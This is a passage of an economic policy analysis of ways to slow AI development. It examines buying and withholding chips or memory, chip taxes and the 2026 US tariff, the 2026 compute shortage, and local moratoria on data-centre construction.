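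AI Impacts (2023) calls the supply of GPUs "highly inelastic" in the short run, because making one takes about three months and building a new plant takes three to five years and costs $10 billion to $20 billion. Over a year or two, though, manufacturers can add packaging lines and outbid phone makers for silicon. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from about 70 to 75 per cent, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. A supply elasticity of 3 is a reasonable guess over several years but much too high for the first few months. Other users might therefore lose nearly 20 per cent of new chips at first and only 5 per cent later.

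### What it would cost

Buying a fifth of all AI chips would cost at least $71 billion a year, based on a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the rate of the quarter to July 2026, or $86 billion at the rate Nvidia reported for the next quarter. The full cost would be higher because Google, Amazon and AMD also supply AI chips. The purchases would also push up prices, adding about $4 billion to the $86 billion if supply increases in response and about $20 billion if it does not.

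Spending $86 billion a year on chips would produce a delay of under two months if supply is fixed, or about 12 days once supply responds. The delay would take time to reach its full length because older chips keep running. Buying a fifth of a fixed supply for a year would leave the world with about 12 per cent less compute than it would otherwise have, a delay of about a month.

Buying a constant share of chips reduces the supply but not its growth rate, so the buyer has to keep paying to hold AI the same distance behind schedule. Spending the same sum every year would achieve even less. If Nvidia's sales grew by 75 per cent a year, the money that bought 20 per cent of them this year would buy 11 per cent next year and under 7 per cent the year after.

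To slow growth permanently, the buyer must take a rising share of a growing market. Suppose chip deliveries would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, and the buyer wants deliveries to other users to grow only twofold. If its purchases did not lead manufacturers to produce more, it would have to buy 20 per cent of the chips in the first year, 36 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third. If the value of the market grew by 75 per cent a year from its current $430 billion, this would cost $86 billion, then $271 billion, then $643 billion, before counting any effect of the purchases on prices. The third year's cost is not far below the combined investment that the four largest cloud companies plan for 2026.

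The money also goes to the industry the buyer wants to slow. When *d* is 1, ordinary users spend as much in total as before, so the buyer's entire outlay is extra revenue for chip sellers. They could spend it on new capacity, which would remain if the buyer ran out of money. In the example with a supply elasticity of 3, output has risen by 15 per cent. Once the buyer stopped buying, the price would fall until ordinary users bought all of that output, and for a time they would get about 15 per cent more new chips than if nobody had withheld any.

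### Cryptocurrency miners as a test

Cryptocurrency miners have previously bought large numbers of GPUs to earn coins such as ether, which made those GPUs as unavailable to other users as if they had been stored in a warehouse. AI Impacts reports that GPUs sold for as much as double their list price in late 2017 and early 2018, and four times their list price in 2021. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought 25 per cent of the GPUs shipped in the first quarter of 2021.

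These figures allow a crude estimate of the elasticity of demand. If supply was fixed, and losing a quarter of the cards quadrupled the price for everyone else, their demand elasticity was about 0.2. The true value could be higher, because demand for gaming rose during the pandemic and would have pushed prices up even without miners. It could also be lower, because speculators presumably resold many of their cards to gamers, who would then have lost less than a quarter of the supply. Still, the episode suggests that the short-run elasticity of demand can be much lower than the assumed value of 1.

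When demand for chips is inelastic, withholding them is more expensive if supply is fixed and less effective if supply can grow. With a demand elasticity of 0.2 and fixed supply, taking a fifth of the market would roughly triple the price, so the buyer would pay about $260 billion a year for the same 20 per cent cut. With a supply elasticity of 3 instead, other users would lose only a little over 1 per cent of their chips, because their strong demand would lead manufacturers to replace nearly every chip the buyer took.

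A seller can also discourage customers it doesn't want. In February 2021 Nvidia launched a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, and announced a separate line of products for miners.

The 2021 boom ended when cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022 and GPUs returned to their list prices. Ethereum also changed its design that September so that it no longer needed miners. In *The Fate of GPU Prices and What It Means for AI*, Ng (2022) expected the change to help lower GPU prices.

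There is little sign that the miners slowed AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue jumped in 2017 and kept growing through both booms, and Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute covers a period that includes 2021. This evidence is weak, because miners mostly bought gaming cards, while the largest AI developers used data-centre chips. A commenter on the forum post *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* suggested that ever-growing demand from miners might delay AI by using up hardware or speed it up by rewarding whoever made faster GPUs. It is unclear from the available evidence which effect was larger.

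### Who goes without

The formulas give the total loss to other users but not how it is divided among them. A cloud company with a signed contract will usually get its chips. Universities, start-ups and smaller cloud companies that buy at the current price are the first to go without.

The memory shortage that began in late 2025 shows how much a long-term contract can save a buyer. Burch (2026), in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, reports that the spot price of DDR5, the standard memory in personal computers, rose 600 per cent in the six months to February 2026. The long-term contract prices that phone makers pay rose just over 75 per cent in the year to the last quarter of 2025. The two periods differ, but the gap between the increases is very large.

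Frontier developers can also get chips that would otherwise have gone to other users. OpenAI and Anthropic use a small enough share of the world's compute that the rest of the market could absorb all of a 5 per cent cut. The delays in the table are based on every user losing the same proportion, so they are probably too long for frontier developers, at least in the first years.

Price may not decide who gets chips, because Nvidia often sells them for less than customers would pay. Tom's Hardware reports that demand exceeds supply and that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed. Nvidia therefore has to choose which customers to supply, and it would probably give low priority to a buyer known to want chips only to store them.

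Nvidia would have good reasons to refuse a buyer who planned to keep its chips out of use. It has $32 billion in agreements that entitle it to part of smaller cloud companies' rental income, and idle chips earn no rent. It has also provided $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and a slowdown in AI would put those guarantees at risk. However, a reply to the forum post objected that asking Nvidia to stop making GPUs meant asking it to stop functioning as a business, and buying the chips avoids that problem because Nvidia would still be paid.

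If Nvidia refused to sell, the buyer could go to resellers or pay a cloud company to give up its delivery, but either would probably cost more than buying directly.

### Storage, resale and the law

A chip in storage hardly wears out, but it becomes obsolete. In Barnett's data, performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, an unused chip would be worth at most 46 per cent of its original price after three years. The buyer could accept this loss and sell. With output growing 2.5-fold a year, a buyer who withheld a fifth of all chips and sold each after three years would release only about 1.3 per cent of the number manufacturers were then delivering. This would preserve nearly all of the delay and recover almost half of the money, if customers still wanted older chips that use more electricity for the same work.

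If AI companies agreed among themselves to withhold chips, or chip makers agreed to restrict output, American and European competition authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel. A single buyer acting alone is harder to challenge. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill complained that a larger rival had bid up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The US Supreme Court held that such a plaintiff must show that the rival was selling its products at a loss and was likely to recover the money later. A charity that never sold chips or AI services would have no sales through which to recover its money, but an AI company that deprived its competitors of chips might recover its own.

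Company law is also an obstacle. Directors of an ordinary company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, so they would need a business reason to pay for idle hardware. For a frontier developer, the obvious reason is to hold back rivals, but that motive could be used against it in a competition case. A charity has no shareholders, but its directors would have to show that withholding chips served its stated purpose.

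A government could also intervene directly. In March 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to forbid the hoarding of scarce medical supplies, including masks and ventilators. It might treat stockpiled AI chips the same way if officials thought the chips were vital to national security.

### Buying the capacity to make chips

Buying chips and storing them encourages manufacturers to make more, so a buyer might do better to acquire the means of making chips. Harstad (2012) studied a close parallel in climate economics. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* examines what a group of countries that wants to limit climate change should do about countries that refuse to join. Those countries burn more coal if the group burns less, because the world price falls, and they mine more if the group mines less, because the price rises.

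Harstad proposes that the group buy coal deposits in the other countries and leave them in the ground. It should choose deposits that are barely worth mining, because their owners expect little profit and will sell cheaply. Each selling country keeps the mines it would have worked anyway, but has no slightly costlier ones to open if the price rises a little. Its supply is then locally inelastic, so *s* is zero in the formulas above, and the group can cut its own mining without causing more mining elsewhere. On Harstad's assumptions, the result is as efficient as if every country had cooperated.

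Buying finished chips is like buying coal that has already been mined. The equivalent of Harstad's method would be to buy chip factories, or their production slots, and leave them unused. People sometimes pay for this kind of restraint. In a 1987 deal that Harstad describes, Conservation International and a foundation paid $100,000 for $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt in exchange for the protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

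The analogy fails mainly because companies can build more chip factories. Harstad recognises a milder form of this problem, as his result is weaker if high prices encourage countries to search for new deposits, or if they search only to sell what they find. He suggests paying them not to search. But a search for coal may find nothing, whereas a chip maker with enough money and time can be fairly confident of getting a working plant. The owner of an idle factory could also use the payment to build another.

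Harstad's proposal also relies on buying deposits that are barely profitable, but few memory or packaging lines are barely profitable during a shortage. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and that SK Hynix has orders through 2029, so such capacity would be expensive to buy. Harstad also worries that a country might sell a deposit and then nationalise it. Chip factories carry a similar risk, because governments now treat them as strategic assets and would probably not let one stand idle.

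ASML's EUV machines are the closest equivalent to a coal deposit, because no other company sells them. But ASML could respond by building more, and buying the machines would take years to affect data centres.

### Memory as a cheaper target

A buyer could instead withhold one essential component, such as memory, without which the processors would be useless. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent in the quarter to October, so its products cost about 25 cents to make per dollar of sales. If memory accounts for 63 per cent of that, as Epoch AI estimated for late 2025, it costs about 16 cents. Withholding the memory for a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales would then cost roughly $14 billion a year instead of $86 billion.

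But Nvidia would pay far more than 16 cents for memory to avoid losing a dollar of sales. It could pay almost six times the original price and still break even on the chip. If bidding pushed the price that high, withholding the memory would cost about $78 billion, and most of the saving would be gone. Withholding memory is therefore cheap only if the buyer secures it before anyone else reacts.

Most of the relevant capacity already has a customer. Of Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following fiscal year. A new buyer could offer to pay suppliers in advance, but Nvidia has said it might do the same to help them expand faster. Unless the contract prevented it, a supplier could also use the new buyer's prepayment for memory meant to be kept out of use to build another memory plant.

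Buying shares in suppliers is no easier. A small stake gives no control over output, and a controlling shareholder who shut down profitable factories would face lawsuits from the other shareholders and the government.

Users can also find ways to use less memory. Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale* (2026) describes a compression method from Google, TurboQuant, that cut one of the main uses of memory in running a model by a factor of up to six in laboratory tests. Clubic doubts that this will reduce total demand, since developers tend to use such savings to run larger models. Either way, such compression would make withholding memory less effective at limiting AI.

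### OpenAI's memory agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI reached agreements for so much memory that some observers accused it of trying to deny memory to others. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to increase production for its Stargate data-centre project, with a target of 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month. A wafer is the silicon disc on which manufacturers make chips, and DRAM is the working memory of computers and is also used to make high-bandwidth memory. According to DIGITIMES (2025), the two companies together made between 1.1 and 1.15 million DRAM wafers a month, and the analysts TechInsights expected world output of 2.25 million. The target therefore equalled 40 per cent of expected world output and about 80 per cent of the two companies' output.

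Prices then rose steeply. Burch puts the increase in DRAM prices at over 600 per cent by February 2026.

Within weeks, *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal* argued that one of OpenAI's primary goals was to deprive the market of memory. Its author, Tom, makes hardware videos under the name Moore's Law Is Dead. He points out that OpenAI signed both agreements on the same day, and his unnamed industry sources say neither supplier knew the size of the other's deal. He adds that the agreements covered unfinished wafers, which OpenAI was not ready to use and might simply store. But he also blames the shortage on panic buying by other companies and unusually low stocks.

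Burch tried to show that OpenAI had ordered more than it needed. She assumed that it would buy 900,000 wafers a month for a year, or 10.8 million, and estimated that a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need only about 3 million. She suggested that OpenAI might be stockpiling for later growth or trying to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. She counted some of the memory twice in her estimate. Three million circuit boards at half a wafer each need 1.5 million wafers, so her assumptions imply an even larger excess.

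The assumption about purchases is much weaker. Burch quotes a South Korean presidential adviser who said that OpenAI was seeking 900,000 wafers "in 2029". He may have meant a monthly rate to be reached by that year, in which case OpenAI might buy far less before then, or the total for the year, which would be too small for the cluster in her calculation.

According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* (2026), both agreements were letters of intent that did not oblige OpenAI to buy any chips. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle abandoned a planned expansion of their data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas. The Deep Dive treats this as a sign that the demand behind the agreements was fading.

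Later reports suggest that OpenAI wanted memory for its own use. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of high-bandwidth memory in the second half of the year, for a processor OpenAI had designed with Broadcom. About half a million Nvidia B200 chips contain that much memory. By November, TechRadar was listing OpenAI among the companies whose demand exceeded their capacity.

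In ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Calls RAM In Home PCs 'Terrible' Amid Global Memory Shortage* (2026), Altman calls it "quite terrible" for scarce DRAM to sit in personal computers that use it 5 per cent of the time. This fits Burch's suspicion that OpenAI would prefer people not to run models at home. But Altman was objecting to memory going unused, and that objection would apply even more strongly to wafers stored in a warehouse.

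If OpenAI meant to deprive its rivals of memory, it failed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals* reports that SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, was pursuing memory agreements worth $750 billion with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Samsung had agreed a $200 billion partnership with Broadcom, which designs AI chips for Google. The public evidence shows that OpenAI reserved memory aggressively and that other buyers panicked, but not that OpenAI bought memory to leave it unused or to deny it to competitors.

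The episode is discouraging for someone who wants to slow AI, whatever OpenAI intended, because manufacturers responded by shifting memory supply towards AI. Samsung switched some production from storage chips to DRAM, and Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on data centres. TrendForce relays a report that SK Hynix was preparing new plants to help meet OpenAI's demand. Buyers of ordinary electronics suffered most. Clubic reports that the research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4 per cent in 2026, while data centres were on course to take 70 per cent of all memory chips made that year.

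## Raising the price of chips

Buying chips to store them raises the price for AI companies, but it also gives money to the industry the buyer wants to slow. A tax on chips raises the price too, but the government keeps the difference between what buyers pay and what chip makers receive. Chip makers then earn less on each chip and have less reason to build new plants.

The tax could be a levy on every chip sold, a tariff on imported chips, or a licence fee for each chip an operator installs. A flat licence fee per company would deter small developers but barely affect large ones, because it would not raise the price of each additional chip.

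### How much of the tax buyers pay

Pass-through is the share of a tax that ends up in the price buyers pay. For a small tax it is *s* / (*s* + *d*), where *s* and *d* are again the elasticities of supply and demand. If manufacturers cannot change their output, *s* is zero and so is pass-through. The same number of chips is on sale and customers will pay no more for them than before, so the sellers absorb the tax.

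Suppose every country taxes AI chips at 50 per cent, chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of compute, and AI companies have fixed dollar budgets, so their demand elasticity for compute is 1. If buyers bear the whole tax, compute costs 30 per cent more and the same budget buys 23 per cent less of it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay is ln 1.3 / ln 5 years, or about two months. The table shows how the result changes when sellers absorb part of the tax.

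| Supply elasticity | Rise in price buyers pay for chips | Fall in what sellers receive | Rise in cost of compute | Fall in new compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% | none |
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 17% | 14% | 36 days |
| 3 | 40% | 7% | 24% | 19% | 48 days |
| Unlimited | 50% | 0% | 30% | 23% | 60 days |

Withholding chips works best when supply is fixed. A tax doesn't reduce the number of chips sold in that case, but it works better as supply becomes more flexible. In its first months, while supply is still largely fixed, a worldwide tax might therefore mostly move profit from Nvidia to governments. Nvidia could absorb the whole tax and still make a large profit, because it would keep 67 cents of each dollar it used to receive and spend about 25 cents of that on making the product.

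Nvidia charges less than many customers would pay, so a tax could also raise the price of its chips without reducing how many customers buy. Purchases would fall only once the taxed price was more than some customers in the queue were willing to pay.

The two-month estimate also leaves out algorithmic progress. If methods improve threefold a year, the delay is about five weeks. The delay would build up gradually, as with withheld chips.

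Under the table's assumptions, the tax would raise roughly $140 billion to $165 billion a year from Nvidia's annual data-centre sales of about $430 billion. A private buyer would have to spend at least $86 billion a year to withhold a fifth of the same chips.

The 60 per cent share is close to published estimates. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that chips make up about 54 per cent of data centre spending. The rest goes on buildings, power, cooling and other equipment, and a chip tax does not raise the price of these.

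The weakest assumption is the elasticity of demand. Companies that expect very large returns from AI may pay more for chips rather than buy fewer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, chip rents could rise much further before they reduced demand. A tool that returned five times its cost would still return 3.8 times if that cost rose by 30 per cent. If the demand elasticity were 0.2, as the cryptocurrency boom suggested for gaming cards, the delay would be 12 days even with full pass-through.

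But these are average returns. Companies put compute to its most valuable uses first, then to less valuable ones, and a tax would make them drop the least valuable. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry and also helps AI companies find chips to rent, offers little evidence about those least valuable uses.

### A tax that rises every year

A tax at a constant rate reduces chip purchases once but does not slow their growth after that, so a government that wanted to keep slowing growth would have to raise the rate repeatedly.

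Suppose a government wanted to tax chips so that the cost of compute, relative to the untaxed cost, rose by 30 per cent a year, compounded. If sellers passed the whole tax on to buyers and chips made up 60 per cent of the untaxed cost, the tax would have to be 50 per cent in the first year, 115 per cent in the second, 200 per cent in the third and about 450 per cent in the fifth. This would roughly cancel the improvement in performance per dollar that Barnett found, so a dollar would buy about the same amount of computing power each year.

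Compute would still grow, because AI companies' budgets are growing. In the example, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.8-fold a year. A milestone five years away would arrive almost a year late if methods did not improve, and about six months late if they improved threefold a year regardless of compute. These delays are several times those from a constant 50 per cent tax, but a tax of 450 per cent would give companies a very strong incentive to smuggle chips or lobby for repeal.

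A schedule of increases could also backfire at first. If companies knew the tax would more than double next year, they would try to buy their chips this year. A government could limit this by making the first increase immediately and taxing chips that companies already hold.

### The American chip tariff

The United States already has a tariff on AI chips, but it exempts nearly all the chips that American developers use. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed the 25 per cent tariff in January 2026 on a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them. Imports for American data centres are exempt, as are imports for start-ups, research and development, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres.

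The remaining charge falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The law firm White & Case's summary, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes the taxed goods as those "not intended for use in the United States". National Law Review gives the example of companies that import Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X and then re-export them to China.

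The tariff has had almost no effect on American AI development. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid little or no tariff on them. At the full rate, they would have owed about $36 billion. American Action Forum, a think tank, estimated that a 25 per cent chip tariff with generous exemptions could raise costs by $4 billion.

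The exemption for data centres may not last. The proclamation ordered the commerce secretary to report to the president on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. It also described a second phase of broader tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found in late August that no report had appeared, though the proclamation did not require the secretary to publish one. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay the coming tariff (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

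In November the administration proposed separate tariffs on goods from 14 economies, and again exempted AI hardware. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* lists servers, chips, storage and most chip-making equipment as exempt, although importers would pay up to 10 per cent more on some technology from China. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) notes that the exempt goods from Taiwan and South Korea are crucial to the AI build-out.

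The rate for the broader chip tariff was still unknown at the end of November. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that Taiwan has negotiated a limit in advance, with no duty on chips within a quota and at most 15 per cent on the rest. If every chip in American data centres were taxed at 15 per cent, and chips were 54 per cent of the cost, compute there would cost 8 per cent more. With a demand elasticity of 1, the delay would be less than three weeks.

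CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that also funded the CSIS study, predicts much more damage. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes that 78 per cent of data-centre spending goes on computing equipment, that 80 per cent of this equipment is imported, and that buyers pay nearly all of a 25 per cent tariff. Multiplying the three percentages gives a tax of 15.6 per cent on data-centre investment. CCIA predicts that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about 20 per cent of the capacity planned for the United States between 2026 and 2030.

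That total depends on guesses about three groups of builders. CCIA expects the largest cloud companies, which pay from their own cash flow, to delay or move 10 per cent of their plans. It expects developers that depend on debt, such as CoreWeave, to delay or move 40 per cent, because the tax would use up roughly their entire return of 11 to 19 per cent. That reasoning compares a one-time rise in cost with a yearly return. If a project earned 15 per cent a year for five years, a 15.6 per cent rise in cost would still leave a return of about 9 per cent a year. Heavy borrowing would increase the owners' loss, so CCIA is probably right that these developers would suffer more than the largest cloud companies, but its 40 per cent estimate looks too high.

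### Moving to untaxed countries

CCIA's 20 per cent figure includes data centres that companies would build in other countries instead, which would still add to the world's compute. CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as likely destinations. A tax in one country therefore slows AI less than a worldwide tax at the same rate, and leaves that country with a smaller share of the chips.

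American buyers would probably also pay a larger share of a national tariff than of a worldwide tax, because Nvidia has little reason to absorb the tariff for them if it can sell the same chip abroad for the full price. Nvidia could not redirect all its American sales this way, since the United States receives so much of the world's AI compute that other countries could not take all of it at the old price.

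Companies can use untaxed chips without moving their staff by renting computing power over the internet. In November 2026, new American restrictions threatened to stop data centres elsewhere in Asia from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that these data centres began offering the capacity to American customers. A tariff on imported hardware would not apply to such rentals, so a government would also have to tax the use of foreign computing power. Shortages of electricity and finished buildings abroad would limit how quickly companies could move their computing there, but these shortages would matter less the longer the tax lasted.

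### The 2026 shortage

In 2026 chip prices rose about as much as they would have under a substantial tax. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing power, found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before that, most people in the industry had expected rents for this ageing chip to fall.

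Rents for newer chips rose further. From January to October, they increased by 160 per cent for the H200 and 120 per cent for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Renting another Blackwell chip, the B300, cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute quoted in The Business Times. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia told investors in November that some customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100s and H200s were paying twice the original rate.

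Exact rental prices depend heavily on who measures them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a B300 price of $10.85, about 50% more than Liquid Compute's latest figure of $7.19.

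By then, both indices showed B300 rents falling. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic had decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Asian capacity that had lost its Chinese customers may have caused part of the fall in rents.

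Hardware also became more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis, memory prices rose sixfold in a year. Makers of AI servers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to postpone or abandon installations. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that by November sellers including Dell and Lenovo were asking some customers for 25 to 30 per cent more, and sometimes 45 per cent more, than they had agreed to pay months earlier. Buyers kept accepting the increases because they considered computing power strategically important.

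### Who went without

Small customers had the most trouble. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Some of the larger specialist cloud companies had stopped renting out single machines. AI companies were reserving huge clusters for four or five years and renewing their leases on older chips, so those chips did not return to the market.

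List prices rose for customers without such contracts. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October the hourly price of an H100 rose from $5.19 to $5.97 on Amazon's prepaid service and from $3.29 to $3.99 at Runpod, which rents chips to smaller users. SpaceX's small customers had been paying well above the bulk rates it gave Anthropic and Google. A chip tax would probably add to small customers' disadvantage, because companies that already owned chips could charge higher rents for them without paying the tax. The American tariff's exemption for start-ups would help only those that import chips themselves, not those that rent them.

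Large companies rationed chips internally. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune that his staff wanted more GPUs but that Nvidia's chief executive would tell him they were already sold. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's president described allocating chips as "pain and suffering". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was forgoing some projects because it lacked compute, without naming them.

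Some postponements in 2026 had causes other than expensive chips. OpenAI paused its British data-centre project in April, citing energy costs, and was also limiting its spending before a possible stock-market listing. CCIA cites the abandoned expansion in Abilene as evidence that rising costs can stop a large project, but The Deep Dive treated it as a sign of weakening demand.

### Why progress continued

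Prices rose during the shortage because demand was growing faster than supply, but supply was still growing quickly, and the world had far more AI compute at the end of the shortage than at the beginning. The fact that frontier developers kept releasing better models throughout is therefore only weak evidence that high prices do not slow AI. A tax would raise the price while leaving the world with less compute than it would otherwise have had.

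The cloud companies that gave up installations when servers became more expensive are somewhat better evidence, because they did respond to cost. But their decisions may have had little effect on total compute, since every available chip was being sold and another customer could take the ones they declined. The shortage is therefore good evidence about who loses access when chips become expensive, but not about how much a tax would reduce total compute.

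High prices also encourage developers to do more with each chip. Catanzaro said that scarcity inside Nvidia was driving his team to make its Nemotron models more efficient. If the 50 per cent tax in the example made developers 10 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been, the delay would shrink from two months to just over five weeks. If a government later repealed the tax, developers could use their more efficient methods on cheaper chips.

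Greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. Nvidia said in November that the price of AI output had fallen by almost 60 per cent since May and that the resulting growth in use had helped push rents up. In April, Catanzaro had cited the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something in total once they can use it more efficiently. Efficiency gains could therefore make companies more willing to pay a chip tax, and a government would have to set a higher rate to get the same reduction in compute.

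## Blocking or deterring data-centre construction

AI companies kept buying chips as prices rose in 2026, but chips are useless without a building and electricity. In the United States, county boards, utilities and state agencies can each withhold something a data centre needs. They did so unusually often in 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Where a project can be held up

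A developer first needs permission to build on the land, usually from a city council or county board. These bodies can stop taking applications while they write new rules. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* counts more than 30 of these pauses, or moratoria, in North Carolina since February, lasting from several months to a year. Permanent bans are rarer. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first in September, according to Urbano's *Data Centers* (2026). Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that permanent bans will fail in court because they exclude a lawful use of land altogether.

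Developers can also sue over a temporary moratorium, for example by arguing that the council had no power to impose it or skipped a required step. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that several places have rescinded or replaced their moratoria in response to lawsuits. Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Residents can also sue to overturn a permit. Courts have decided too few of these cases to show how long they usually take.

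In some states, residents can also force a referendum on a rezoning, which holds up the project until the vote. Residents everywhere can vote out officials who approve data centres.

State agencies issue permits for air pollution and for runoff from building sites. A governor can suspend these permits quickly. The suspension in Texas lasted eight weeks, and New York's may last a year.

Getting electricity often takes longer. The local utility and the regional grid operator decide when a site can connect. Large projects in Texas had to apply by 10 July 2026 for a study whose results were due nine months later, and the state set that timetable before its pause. A site also needs transformers, which take 128 to 144 weeks to arrive, and switchgear, which takes 45 to 80, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Introl sells data-centre services and its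 figures may not be representative, but other reports also attribute delays to equipment shortages. A developer that generates its own power avoids the wait for the grid but has to find turbines and get an air permit for them.

Water utilities can refuse to serve data centres. Legal 500 describes an authority owned by several municipalities that suspended water and sewer connections for data centres while it studied how to regulate them. Such a suspension lasts as long as the study, and developers can shorten the dispute by choosing cooling systems that reuse water.

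Lenders and insurers have no formal say over data-centre construction, but few developers can build without them. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) warns that the Texas pause could disrupt financing timetables, leases and equipment orders. Investors reacted sharply when Texas elected a governor who had promised a moratorium. By midday on 5 November, an index of shares in specialist AI cloud companies had fallen 12 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). If one lender or insurer refuses a project, the delay lasts only until the developer finds another, so these delays have no typical length.

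### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and separated $18 billion of blocked projects from $46 billion of delayed ones. The total for 2025 alone was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

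These totals are a poor measure of lost computing power. The quarterly figures combine blocked and delayed projects, so a project that loses three months counts as much as one its developer abandons. If the blocked share were still 28 per cent, as in the first report, opponents would have stopped about $55 billion of projects in the first half of 2026 and delayed the other $143 billion. They may also have claimed credit for some projects that were failing anyway for lack of power or customers.

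Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found far more delays than cancellations. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that the firm's database had only nine cancelled projects in February, while more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late. For 2026, Sightline expected delays at 30 to 50 per cent of 140 projects with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists Sightline's reasons as limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. The estimate does not separate the three, so it does not show how much delay local opposition causes.

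Construction has nevertheless kept growing. The property firm CBRE found 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, a record and 25 per cent more than a year before. Tenants had already leased 80 per cent of it, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Opposition may have reduced the total, but it has not stopped the build-out.

### Projects that would never have been built

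Cancelling a project reduces future compute only if it would otherwise have been built. Developers often request power at several sites and then build at one. By August, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. The head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the requested demand would never arrive.

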